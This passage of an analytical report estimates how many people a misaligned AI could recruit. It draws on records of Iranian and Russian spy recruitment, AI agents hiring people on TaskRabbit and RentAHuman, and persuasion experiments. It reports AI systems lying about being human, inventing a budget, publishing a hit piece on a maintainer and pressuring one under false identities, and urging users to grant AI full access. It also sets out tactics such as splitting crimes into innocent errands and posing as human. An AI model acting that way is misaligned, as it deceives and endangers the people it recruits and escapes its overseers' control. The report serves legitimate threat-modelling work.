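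A recruiting government loses very little when its operatives are arrested. *This is how Iran recruited dozens of Israeli spies* (2025), a commentary in Israel Hayom, notes that most recruits were caught when the Americans and Soviets attempted mass recruitment during the Cold War, but argues that Iran has little to lose from failure. AP points out that even a failed plot can help Russia by taking up European security services' time. *The Scale of Russian Sabotage Operations Against Europe's Critical Infrastructure* (2025), from the London defence institute IISS, found that European and NATO responses had done little to reduce the campaign.

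Russian handlers stay in Russia or Belarus, where European police cannot reach them, and their government denies involvement. A misaligned AI whose developers could still restrict it would have more to lose from each arrest, so it would probably have to approach fewer people.

When someone refuses a recruiter and reports the approach, the report can also expose the recruiter's other conversations. More than 100 Israelis recently told the authorities about suspicious approaches, and most of the profiles they reported were already known to Israeli agencies, according to i24NEWS's *More than 100 Israelis report Iranian recruitment attempts*. But many people who know about a recruit don't report it. Eight other soldiers are suspected of knowing what the two air force technicians were doing and failing to report it.

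### The missing refusals

None of these records shows how many people handlers approached. CNN found that Iranian agents send thousands of messages offering paid work, but nobody has matched those messages to the people who accepted. Thousands of Israelis also received a text openly inviting them to cooperate with Iranian intelligence, according to JNS's *Thousands of Israelis receive text messages from Tehran's spies*, which also mentions more than 30 espionage cases over two and a half years. Dividing the cases by the recipients would not give a recruitment rate, because the cases did not come from that message.

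The missing data can distort a yield enormously. Suppose that a share *a* of the people approached accept, that the authorities catch a share *c* of those who accept, and that a share *f* of those who refuse report the approach. If an analyst treats everyone known to the authorities as the full list of people approached, the acceptance rate will appear to be:

apparent rate = a × c ÷ (a × c + (1 − a) × f)

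If 1% of the people approached accept, the authorities catch half of these recruits, and one refuser in 1,000 reports the approach, the recorded acceptance rate would be 83% instead of 1%. Most people who ignore a strange message never mention it to anyone, so real records probably overstate the acceptance rate too.

The 72 people identified in Israel and the 100 or so who reported approaches also give a rough estimate of the acceptance rate, but it depends on how many refusers report. The two counts cover different periods, but this illustration assumes that they came from the same campaign and that the authorities caught half of those who accepted. The acceptance rate would then be about 13% if 10% of refusers reported the approach, 1.4% if 1% did, and 0.14% if 0.1% did. These estimates differ by a factor of about 90, and nobody has measured the reporting rate.

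The counts are more useful as minimums. Handlers found at least 72 people in Israel in under two years and, if the SBU is right, about 1,380 in Ukraine in under three. Whether more messages would have found many more people depends on whether the campaigns were limited by recruiters' capacity or by the supply of willing people. The Shin Bet reported a 400% rise in 2025, which might have helped answer this, but The Jerusalem Post describes it as a rise in recruitment attempts in one article and in plots to use Israelis as spies in another. The published figures also don't include a matching count of recruits for each year.

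## AI agents that have hired or approached people

Police records of hired saboteurs leave out nearly everyone who refused. AI systems have approached people in more open settings, including a public marketplace that shows how many people viewed and applied for each job. These cases therefore provide some of the missing data on how many people saw an offer. They have other weaknesses, since most of the jobs were harmless and humans often helped the AI systems hire people.

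### The TaskRabbit worker

The best-known case comes from tests of GPT-4 before its release in 2023. ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, was testing whether the model could gain resources and copy itself without human help. The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's safety report, contained a short excerpt in which the model lied to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. GPT-4 was trying to get him to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs.

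The full account in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows that GPT-4 did less on its own than the excerpt suggests. The researchers' prompt told GPT-4 that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a person to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They also supplied a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 wrote the job description, offered $20, chose a worker from a list and exchanged messages with him, while a researcher carried out its browser commands by hand.

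The worker opened the account, but the service then required a CAPTCHA at login. GPT-4 planned to pass the problem to another copy of itself, and a researcher replaced that plan with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The worker solved one. When a second appeared, he asked, half joking, whether he was dealing with a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was one and told him it had a vision impairment. He solved the second CAPTCHA too, but it had already timed out, and the researcher ended the test.

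GPT-4 chose one worker and he accepted, but one acceptance means little on a site where people are waiting for this kind of offer. The lie may not have mattered, since the worker had already opened the account and solved a CAPTCHA before he asked his question, and nobody knows whether the truth would have stopped him. People had been selling the same service to automated customers for years. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) cites research that found human solvers working for as little as $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs. The worker knew what the task was and what it was for, but not who wanted it done.

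OpenAI also reported that, in preliminary tests, GPT-4 was ineffective at acquiring resources and replicating on its own.

### An event in a park

In 2025, AI agents approached people who knew they were dealing with AI. The agents were part of AI Village, a public experiment in which several AI models pursue long-term goals, each with its own computer and internet access, while visitors watch and talk to them. Four agents chose the goal of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people in person. AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* records whom they asked.

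| Request | Whom the agents asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Host the event | Venues, in eight emails over 26 days | No booking; one venue wanted $7,500 |
| Run the event on the day | Two people who had registered to attend | Both agreed |
| Run the event on the day | Readers of one agent's Twitter account | One volunteer, who got the role |
| Attend | Unknown number; the aim was 100 | 23 people came |

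The venue emails failed mostly because the agents had no money, although one of them, OpenAI's o3, had invented a budget. After 20 days the people running the experiment told the agents to stop looking and choose a park. Both registered guests agreed to help, but they had already shown interest by registering, much like the people who wrote to ISIS recruiters first.

Larissa Schiavo, the volunteer from Twitter, writes in *PRIMARY HOPE* that she volunteered because she was curious, free that evening and comfortable with public speaking. She was working with Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve rights, and she thought it would be good for humans to have a record of responding reasonably to harmless requests from AI. She was also flattered that the agents' notes listed her as their "PRIMARY HOPE". For a moment this made her feel that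 she alone could save the event, though she thought the effect was probably unintended.

Most of the people who came either knew her, including her fiancé and one of her bosses, or were interested in AI safety. Her contacts made up part of the turnout, just as friends and relatives brought people into extremist groups and sabotage jobs. The organisers also helped by providing someone to stream the event, and visitors helped by repeatedly telling the agents that the 93-person mailing list they spent four days searching for had never existed.

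Models from 2025 or earlier made blunders like that, and a better AI organiser would need less help. But it might not find volunteers so easily once events run by AI are no longer a novelty. Schiavo also wasn't willing to do whatever an AI asked. She offered to buy a cake and spend up to $100 on supplies for a second event, but expected to overrule any request that made no sense.

### RentAHuman in February 2026

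RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, presents itself as a place where AI agents can hire people. A person can post a job in a web browser, or a program can post one directly. The site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of opening. Mehta and Deshkumar, independent researchers, downloaded all 303 publicly visible listings on 20 February. The listings offered 12,049 places in total, as one listing can ask for hundreds of workers. The median price was $25 per worker, excluding two joke listings at about $1 million each.

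Mehta and Deshkumar report 50,953 applications for these places, but their breakdown by type of poster adds up to 29,953. The difference is exactly 21,000, which looks like an error in one of the figures. Depending on which total is right, between 5% and 9% of the listings' 568,948 views led to an application. This is the closest figure in this record to an acceptance rate, but it is a share of views rather than people, and most viewers had presumably come to the site for work. Even if every application came from a different person, fewer than one in ten registered workers had applied for any of these jobs.

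Very few applicants got a place. Mehta and Deshkumar's figures imply that about 2.4% of places were filled (295 of 12,049). Another of their tables gives a fill rate of 0.8%, so the exact rate is unclear, but it is certainly low. They write that 295 of the 303 listings, or 97.4%, were filled or partly filled, but this cannot be right, because they also count 168 listings as still open and 50 as cancelled. They attribute 194 of the 295 to just nine listings, which only makes sense if the 295 are places.

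The posters received at least 100 applications for every place they filled, so the 2.4% does not measure people's reluctance to work for an AI.

Some posters may never have meant to pay. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, sent a screenshot to prove they had followed it, and was neither accepted nor paid. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no filled places, which Mehta and Deshkumar take as a sign that posters systematically collect work from applicants before accepting anyone. They may be right, but they tried only one job, and the listings would look the same if posters had lost interest and closed them.

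### Automated posts and independent AI

Programs posted 99 of the 303 listings, or 32.7%. Of these, 47 came through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI models use other software, and 52 came through API keys, which any program can use. Mehta and Deshkumar call 32.7% a minimum for automated posting, since a program can also post through a web browser and look like a person. The share posted by AI systems that decided for themselves to hire someone could be lower, because a person can write a short script that posts 50 jobs or tell an assistant exactly what to post.

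The researchers looked for further signs of automation. The busiest MCP account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, under three names, one of them "Claude". Many titles followed the same template. Some listings told workers to send their results to web addresses where software could collect them. A few of these addresses began with 127.0.0.1, which always refers to the computer using it, so workers who followed the instruction would have sent the results to their own machines. Mehta and Deshkumar reasonably argue that a human poster would have had no use for such an address. But this part of the pipeline, which they describe as running without human review, would not have worked with that address either.

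All of this is good evidence that software posted the jobs, but much weaker evidence about who wanted them done. The researchers mention an account called "Cursor Agent", apparently a programming assistant, that posted seven software and design jobs, possibly without its user's knowledge. They also describe a listing for someone to meet a man in Barcelona at an exact time with a cold soft drink. Krook reproduces what appears to be the same listing, which begins "My human David needs someone to meet him today". If an AI wrote it, the AI was running an errand for its user, and there is no evidence that it acted against his wishes.

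Workers could not easily tell whether a job came from an AI, because the site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every one that used a program. People who registered knew the site's premise, so the idea of an AI employer evidently did not deter them, but the records can't show whether knowing that a particular job came from an AI would have changed anyone's mind.

### The listings in May

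A later study suggests that many of the site's listings were not open offers of work. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected 981 listings on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. Coders excluded 202 because they were promotional, offered services or didn't ask anyone to do anything. Of the remaining 779, 404 were already cancelled. Two rival sites were nearly empty, and in August one had no open jobs and the other had four.

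Interest from workers may also have fallen. In February, half the listings had at least 29 applications, but by the end of May only 404 of the 779 real job listings showed any. The two studies selected listings differently, and applications may have stopped appearing for other reasons, so this is at most weak evidence of a decline.

The site labelled the poster as an agent or bot in 72 of the 779 listings (9%). This isn't comparable with February's 32.7%, which is based on how listings reached the site, not on labels. Almost none of the February listings had a poster labelled as AI. The 72 listings came from 20 names, and one name accounts for half of them, so they provide very little independent evidence about how AI employers behave.

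YeckehZaare mainly studied what workers had to do to prove that they had finished a job. About 37% of the job listings asked for a photo, 31% for something that identified the worker and 24% for the use of the worker's own account on another service. Nearly half required some action in the physical world, including 75% of listings with an agent or bot label and 45% of those labelled human. YeckehZaare treats such differences as hypotheses, partly because a single kind of job, research fieldwork, made up 42% of the agent or bot listings. Overall, the two groups were about equally demanding, with 58% of agent or bot listings and 56% of human ones in the top two levels of a six-level scale.

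Demands for proof could help an AI manage people it cannot see, a problem Iran's handlers also had with recruits who cheated them. But asking for identity documents probably deters people from jobs they suspect are illegal, and it leaves a trail for investigators. The documents also give the employer something to use against the worker later. Nobody has measured the net effect. YeckehZaare studied what listings asked for and had no data on who accepted, did the work or was paid.

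### Harmless and harmful work

The RentAHuman totals need to be broken down by type of task, because agreeing to carry a soft drink across Barcelona is not evidence of willingness to hurt someone. In the February study, two coders independently judged whether each listing was relevant to security, then sorted the relevant listings into six categories. Their agreement on relevance was high (kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

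| Category | Listings | Median price per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening email accounts in bulk for someone else |
| Posing as another person | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews under someone else's profile |
| Reconnaissance and checking facts | 12 | $10 | Phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account and leaving a comment |
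| Getting past login checks | 1 | $60 | Helping with one-time passcodes |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

The six categories of abuse contain 35 listings, or about 12% of the total. Elsewhere in the study, Mehta and Deshkumar count 51 abusive listings, or 17%, and don't explain the difference. They write in their summary that all six kinds of abuse were available for a median of $25 per worker, but $25 is the median across all listings on the site, and most of the abusive work cost less.

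Both counts also include jobs that seem innocent. Seven of the 12 reconnaissance listings came from an automated system that asked people to telephone an organisation and report what they learned, as in the library example. The coders also counted the soft drink delivery, because a program that can send someone to a given place at a given time could do so for a worse purpose. These listings show what the site makes possible, but the people who applied for them had agreed only to make a phone call or deliver a drink.

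The more clearly dishonest listings attracted plenty of applicants. One that paid $15 for new email and phone-service accounts received 87 applications from 841 views. That rate, about 10%, is slightly above the highest estimate for the whole site. The passcode listing received 79 applications, and another listing from the poster who wanted someone to impersonate a job candidate received 72, compared with 29 for the median listing.

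It is therefore not hard to find people who will commit minor fraud for strangers, but this was true before AI agents could hire anyone. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found abuse, such as creating fake accounts, in about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, where humans hire freelancers. For this kind of work, records from ordinary freelance sites are probably a much better guide to how many people an AI could recruit than records of extremist recruitment.

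These applications are still weak evidence of willingness to do serious harm. Someone who opens an email account for $15 may see it as clerical work that breaks a company's rules and injures nobody. Applying also takes almost no effort, and some applicants may not have read the listing closely. Most of the places that posters filled were in nine listings, mainly for social media campaigns. None of the six categories is violence, so the study can't be used to estimate how many people would accept a violent job. The Israeli cases of paid espionage are more informative about this. In those cases, people who did small jobs for Iranian handlers mostly stopped short of violence.

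### When the answer is no

An AI that needs one particular person cannot move on to the next applicant if that person refuses. In software projects, for example, a *maintainer* looks after the project and decides which changes to accept. Krook describes an AI agent that wrote and published "a personalized hit piece" about a programmer who had rejected its code. The programmer thought the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code. In a 2026 incident involving the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, an agent used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused.

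Two cases are too few to estimate how often people refuse, and cases in which a maintainer quietly gave in would be less likely to attract attention. The two cases do show agents going beyond a simple request. False identities could be effective because people are influenced by what others seem to think, and a single AI can pose as many people. But pressure also makes a report more likely. The programmer's complaint became public, whereas a worker who declines a $10 errand has no reason to complain.

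### The worker who sees one piece

A hired worker, unlike a maintainer, may never have to decide whether to approve anything. Krook argues that an AI could carry out a crime by dividing it into individually legal errands, such as renting storage space, buying tickets to an event and finding out where it will be held. Each worker would know about only one errand and have no reason to suspect the crime. Krook concludes that even fairly simple agents can commit physical crimes without robots.

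English law calls such a worker an *innocent agent*, someone who unknowingly carries out another person's crime. In the old case of Saunders and Archer, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she handed it to their child, who died. The courts convicted the husband of murder, but not the wife. The law treats the innocent agent as a kind of instrument and holds the planner responsible as if the planner had done the act.

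This works only if a court can convict the planner. An AI is not a legal person and, in law, has no guilty mind. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to make a lot of money. The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people to register the company and organise the meetings. The user did not intend a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the workers may not have known about it, so nobody may be guilty. The argument is about hypothetical cases under UK law, and other countries may treat them differently.

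The worker's protection depends on not knowing about the crime. A person who sets fire to a shop for an AI knows that it is arson, even without knowing that an AI ordered it. In the Estonian restaurant fire, the court still convicted the cousin who did not know about Russia's involvement. Krook adds that a worker who suspects something and deliberately asks no questions may also be guilty, because courts can treat *wilful ignorance* as knowledge.

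The law would probably have little effect on how many fully unwitting people an AI could hire, since they don't suspect a crime. It matters more for people who have doubts. Krook expects that courts may require workers to take reasonable care when dealing with AI agents, for example by checking before they accept a large transfer of money for someone. If workers knew of such a duty, some would refuse and others would ask questions that the AI would have to answer. Krook also notes that if the AI's user can't be traced, the worker may be the only person the police can identify, so the police would have a strong reason to look for a way to prosecute the worker. Even a legally innocent worker could therefore spend months under suspicion, as the two women charged with killing Kim Jong-nam did.

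Websites could stop some of these jobs before anyone accepts them. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules that looked for signs such as requests to create accounts, shared passwords or contact outside the site. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, and by the researchers' count only one was a false alarm. But the researchers wrote the rules after studying the same listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones, and they acknowledge that a careful poster could avoid them by changing the wording. The rules would also miss most of the errands in Krook's example, because a request to rent storage space looks the same whatever the space is for. To notice the plan, a site would have to connect jobs posted from different accounts, and an AI could spread the jobs over several sites.

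## Experiments on whether AI can persuade people to act

Websites can filter job listings, but an AI could also make its request in a private conversation and argue with anyone who hesitates. Experiments can measure how much such a conversation adds by randomly assigning people to a persuasive chat or a neutral one and comparing what the two groups do afterwards. Unlike the police or the job sites, the researchers know about everyone who refused. But they can only ask people to do things that require little of them and do little or no harm.

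### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 paid online participants. The researchers registered their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political subject.

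The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how many more points the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 workers | The tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week with the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
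| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research and some practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, partly spent practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the policy positions themselves and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool showed them how researchers had instructed the AI, how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and what the AI would have written in their place. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did reliably better than the AI. The human rate per conversation is therefore probably too low for current models, at least for changing opinions by text.

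The AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. It sent about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to about the debaters' speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted the effect on opinion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were wrong.

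This limits an AI that pretends to be human. If it sends 300 words one second after receiving a message, it reveals that it is an AI, and if it writes at human speed, it loses the advantage that the experiments measured. Even then, it would match champion debaters, who are probably more persuasive than most human recruiters.

Most of the change in opinion faded. In September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, 2,782 of the participants rated the same positions again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This decline would be a serious problem for an AI that wanted committed recruits, but it would matter much less for one that needed only helpers for limited tasks.

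### A donation test

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Each of 2,888 participants had a conversation and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They talked to an AI, to one of 18 professional canvassers or, in the control group, to an AI about something else. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity over seven years. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, and the researchers told it to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

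Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation from the £1 bonus by 21.3p, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6p. But a recruiter cares more about how many people act than about how much each one gives, and the AI's lead was smaller on that measure. The share of participants who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and the rest of the AI's 14.7p lead came from larger gifts.

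The test may also have put the canvassers at a disadvantage, since street and doorstep fundraisers normally talk to people in person. Hackenburg and colleagues did not slow the AI down in this experiment, so we don't know whether an AI that wrote at human speed would still raise more money. When participants received a new £1 about four and a half months later, having talked to the AI or the canvassers had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

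All four experiments are also limited because the participants had chosen to take paid surveys and were talking to strangers by text. A canvasser at the door or a friend might be more persuasive.

### Signing real petitions

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested a different small act, signing a petition, in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. An AI tried to persuade each participant to sign one of several real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, the treatment of pigs and child poverty. The researchers instructed it not to reveal this aim. Conversations averaged about seven minutes.

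Participants who agreed to sign had to open the petition's website, enter their name and email address, accept updates from the organisation and press a button. They could give up at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished. In the first experiment, in September 2025, people who had talked to the AI about the petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted about something else. In the second, in March 2026, the difference was 19.7 points.

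The effects on other actions were less reliable. In the first experiment, participants gave the organisation about 8p more of their bonus, and were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave money with it when they could switch to another charity. They also clicked a button about two more times in a tedious task that earned money for the organisation, but that result was not statistically significant when the researchers left out the petition on child poverty.

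The researchers also asked how much participants supported each petition, to compare the effect on attitudes with the effect on behaviour. The first experiment tested 15 versions of the persuasive conversation, which combined five AI models with three kinds of instruction. The versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

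The difference between changing opinions and getting signatures was clearest when the AI was instructed to give facts about the issue. In the first experiment, these instructions raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for randomly chosen persuasion instructions. The random instructions added about 13 points to signatures, so the factual ones would have added about 37 if signatures had risen in proportion to support, but they added about 12. In the second experiment, giving facts was among the best ways to change opinions and the worst of the eight ways to get signatures, though it still added 16.2 points. A strategy that let the AI combine all the others added 23.7.

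These correlations are not strong evidence that the two effects are unrelated. With 15 points, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight points the range is wider. The correlations also compare versions of the conversation, not individuals, so people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign.

Even so, the result means that a forecaster can't predict recruits by multiplying an AI's effect on opinion by the rate at which extremist sympathisers act. For example, if an AI moves opinion by 13 points, a forecaster might assume that it wins over 130,000 of every million people it talks to, apply the jihadist figure of one in 650 from sympathy to action, and predict 200 recruits. But a 13-point rise in an average rating could mean that everyone became slightly more favourable, rather than that 13% of people were won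 over. And if two conversations can change opinions by very different amounts and produce the same number of signatures, there is no fixed rate for turning opinion into action, even for something as easy as signing a petition.

The researchers also found that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. The conversation seems to have prompted people who already agreed with the petition to sign it, which fits McCauley and Moskalenko's suggestion that many sympathisers lack only the means and opportunity to act. An AI that openly asked for help taking over would have few supporters to mobilise. It would have many more if it presented the task as work for a popular cause, such as protecting woodland.

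### Advice to cheat

Signing a petition is legal and respectable, so it does not show whether an AI can get people to do something wrong. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*. Participants rolled a die in private and reported the result, earning from 50p for a one to £3 for a six. Before rolling, some read advice to be honest and others advice to lie. Other participants had written half of the advice, and GPT-J, a fairly small language model trained on their texts, had produced the rest. In all, 1,817 people took part.

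Honest reports would average 3.5. People who read no advice reported 3.98 on average, so some lied without encouragement. The average was 4.59 among those who read an AI's advice to lie and 4.58 among those who read a human's. Telling people that an AI had written the advice made no difference, as they reported 4.61 on average. Participants who weren't told guessed the author correctly only half the time.

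The share of people who reported rolling a six rose from 20.65% without advice to 32.44% with a short text from an AI advising them to lie. If everyone had been honest, about 16.67% would have reported a six. Assuming that everyone who rolled a six said so, about 5% of the others falsely claimed one without advice and about 19% did after reading the AI's advice. The advice therefore led roughly an additional one in seven of the people who hadn't rolled a six to lie.

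But the lie was a minor wrong. Nobody could catch the liar, and no identifiable person lost money. Only one participant in ten received the payment for the die, so claiming a six after rolling a one was worth 25p on average. Participants followed the advice that earned them money, but advice to be honest, which would have cost them money, had no effect. This was true whether an AI or a human wrote it, even though there was dishonesty left to reduce. An AI that asked for a sacrifice would also be advising people to act against their own interest, although a die game is a very weak test of how people respond to a serious request.

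People refuse more often when someone else directly instructs them to cheat. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* compared people and AI models that had received written instructions from another person about how to report. When told to cheat as much as possible, the AI models overwhelmingly obeyed, while people were much more likely to refuse and report honestly, although they would have earned more by complying. An AI planning a fraud that needs only a computer might therefore do better to use other AI systems and save its human helpers for jobs that need a body or a legal identity.

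Conversation may also change what people consider wrong. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), participants rated how immoral certain acts were and how much punishment they deserved, before and after discussing them with a chatbot, with a follow-up two weeks later. As the title indicates, some of the changes lasted. The study measured attitudes, and the petition results are a reason not to infer that participants would have committed any of those acts.

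### Orders from a machine

People sometimes do harmful things because someone in authority tells them to. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment at Yale, in which an experimenter told 40 male volunteers to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks. The volunteers did not know that the shocks were fake and that the other man worked for Milgram. Whenever a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set phrases, such as "The experiment requires that you continue." Twenty-six of the 40 continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

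*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) describes a version of Milgram's obedience experiment in which a humanoid robot gave the orders to one group and a human gave them to another. Two people withdrew from each group, all of them late in the procedure, according to Science in Poland. This suggests that some people will obey a machine in a laboratory. But the participants had come to a study run by human scientists, and they may have been trusting the scientists, not the robot. The result may therefore not apply to messages from an anonymous account, which has no laboratory or university behind it.

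The same group later tested a robot as a workplace supervisor in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb et al., 2025). The task was boring and harmed nobody. According to SWPS University in Poland, where the researchers work, 63% obeyed the robot and 75% obeyed a human supervisor. People also worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot.

*Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, by Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, provides the best evidence on whether people follow unethical orders as readily from an AI as from a human. Its four experiments, with 1,701 people in total, consistently found that people follow them less when they come from an AI.

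This seems to conflict with the die experiment, in which knowing that the adviser was an AI changed nothing. One possible explanation is that advice and orders work differently. Advice to lie gives people an excuse to take money they already want, and an AI may provide that excuse as well as a person can. Obedience to an order depends more on the standing of whoever gives it, and people may grant an AI less standing. This is only a guess, because no experiment here varied both the source (human or AI) and the type of message (advice or order). If it is right, an AI would have little reason to hide what it is when offering people a profitable excuse, and more reason to pose as a human when giving orders.

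### Whether models will try

Nobody can ethically run an experiment that tries to talk people into joining ISIS. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) therefore measured whether AI models would attempt such persuasion. They told each model to persuade someone, played by a second model, to accept a statement. A third model judged whether the messages tried to persuade. The 600 statements ranged from harmless opinions to incitement to murder and torture.

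Models were often more willing to persuade someone to commit a crime than to help with it directly. OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted persuasion on 59 of 100 clearly harmful statements, but refused every request for help with the same acts. The judge agreed with human raters 84% of the time. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found in a follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on such topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro attempted it about 90% of the time when set to reason little before answering, and about 25% of the time when set to reason more.

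The category most relevant to a misaligned AI covered statements that undermine human control, such as one urging the user to give the AI full access to a computer system. In 2025, most models tried to persuade users of nearly all of these statements. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of the time in this category and on conspiracy theories. Developers seem to have trained their models much more thoroughly to refuse incitement to violence than to refuse these requests.

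An attempt rate affects how many conversations take place, but not what share of the people approached agree. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, argue that attempts still matter because even a low success rate could do serious harm when the topic is terrorism. Their tests measure whether a model obeys a human who asks for harmful persuasion. A model that refuses might still persuade people for its own purposes, and the researchers acknowledge that covert persuasion would need other tests.

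Experiments on simulated people can't replace the missing human data. In Chen, Lin and colleagues' *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), between 85% and 97% of simulated donors gave to charity after a conversation, and there is no reason to assume that real people would donate as often.

### From a petition to a crime

The available experiments measure whether AI can persuade people to sign petitions, make small donations or tell harmless lies. The worry is about people who would rent servers for a rogue AI or sabotage a power station, and an increase in the smaller acts may not carry over to these.

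Suppose 40% of people would sign a petition without a conversation, and a conversation raises this to 50%. Suppose also that 30 people in a million would commit a dangerous crime for a cause without a conversation. These numbers are invented, though 30 in a million is close to the rate at which US police arrested adult Muslims for supporting ISIS in 2015. The table shows what the same conversation might do to the crime rate under four assumptions that all fit the petition result.

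| Assumption | People per million who would commit the crime | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation adds ten points to any act | 100,030 | 100,000 |
| It raises willingness to do any act by a quarter | about 38 | about 8 |
| It gives everyone the same push towards any act | about 85 | about 55 |
| It works only for cheap acts | 30 | none |

The third row assumes that people's willingness to act for a cause follows a bell curve, and that a person acts when their willingness exceeds a threshold for that act. The threshold for the petition is about 0.25 standard deviations above the average person's willingness, so 40% of people exceed it. If the conversation raises everyone's willingness by 0.25 standard deviations, half of them exceed it. The threshold for the crime is about 4 standard deviations above average, where there are hardly any people, so the same increase moves only about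 55 more people per million past it.

The petition produced a large gain because many people were already close to signing. Few people are close to committing a dangerous act, so a conversation that moves everyone equally will recruit far fewer people. The first row multiplies the ten-point gain by the size of the audience, which absurdly implies that a short chat would turn a tenth of the population into criminals. The other rows are not forecasts either, because nobody has measured which assumption is closest to the truth, and a slightly different curve would change the 55 considerably.

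The gains were also measured among people who were paid to stay in a conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution in the petition study that such attention may be hard to get outside a paid survey. If one in 100 people who received an AI's message stayed for the whole conversation, a gain of 20 percentage points among those who stayed would mean two extra signatures per 1,000 people messaged.

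One way an AI might overcome people's reluctance to commit a dangerous act is to raise its requests gradually, as Iranian and Russian handlers did. A petition strategy that moved participants through increasingly specific promises before asking them to sign added 20.6 points, about as much as most of the other strategies. But this took place within one conversation and ended in a signature. None of the experiments asked participants to carry out a series of increasingly serious acts, and they provide little evidence about the effects of months of contact.

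An AI could also hide the danger, as the two women accused of killing Kim Jong-nam say their recruiters did. People might then agree as often as they do to small acts. The experiments on small acts may therefore be a better guide to how many people an AI could deceive than to how many would knowingly break the law for it, provided the false story holds up until the job is finished.

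## Personal attention at scale

Most of the persuasion experiments gave an AI a few minutes with each person, but ISIS supporters sometimes spent months on one prospect. Extremist recruiting may therefore have had a low yield because recruiters didn't have time to court everyone who might have joined, though the evidence on whether ISIS was short of recruiters' time is mixed. If time was the limit, an AI that could court millions of people at once would recruit far more of them.

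### Thousands of hours for one prospect

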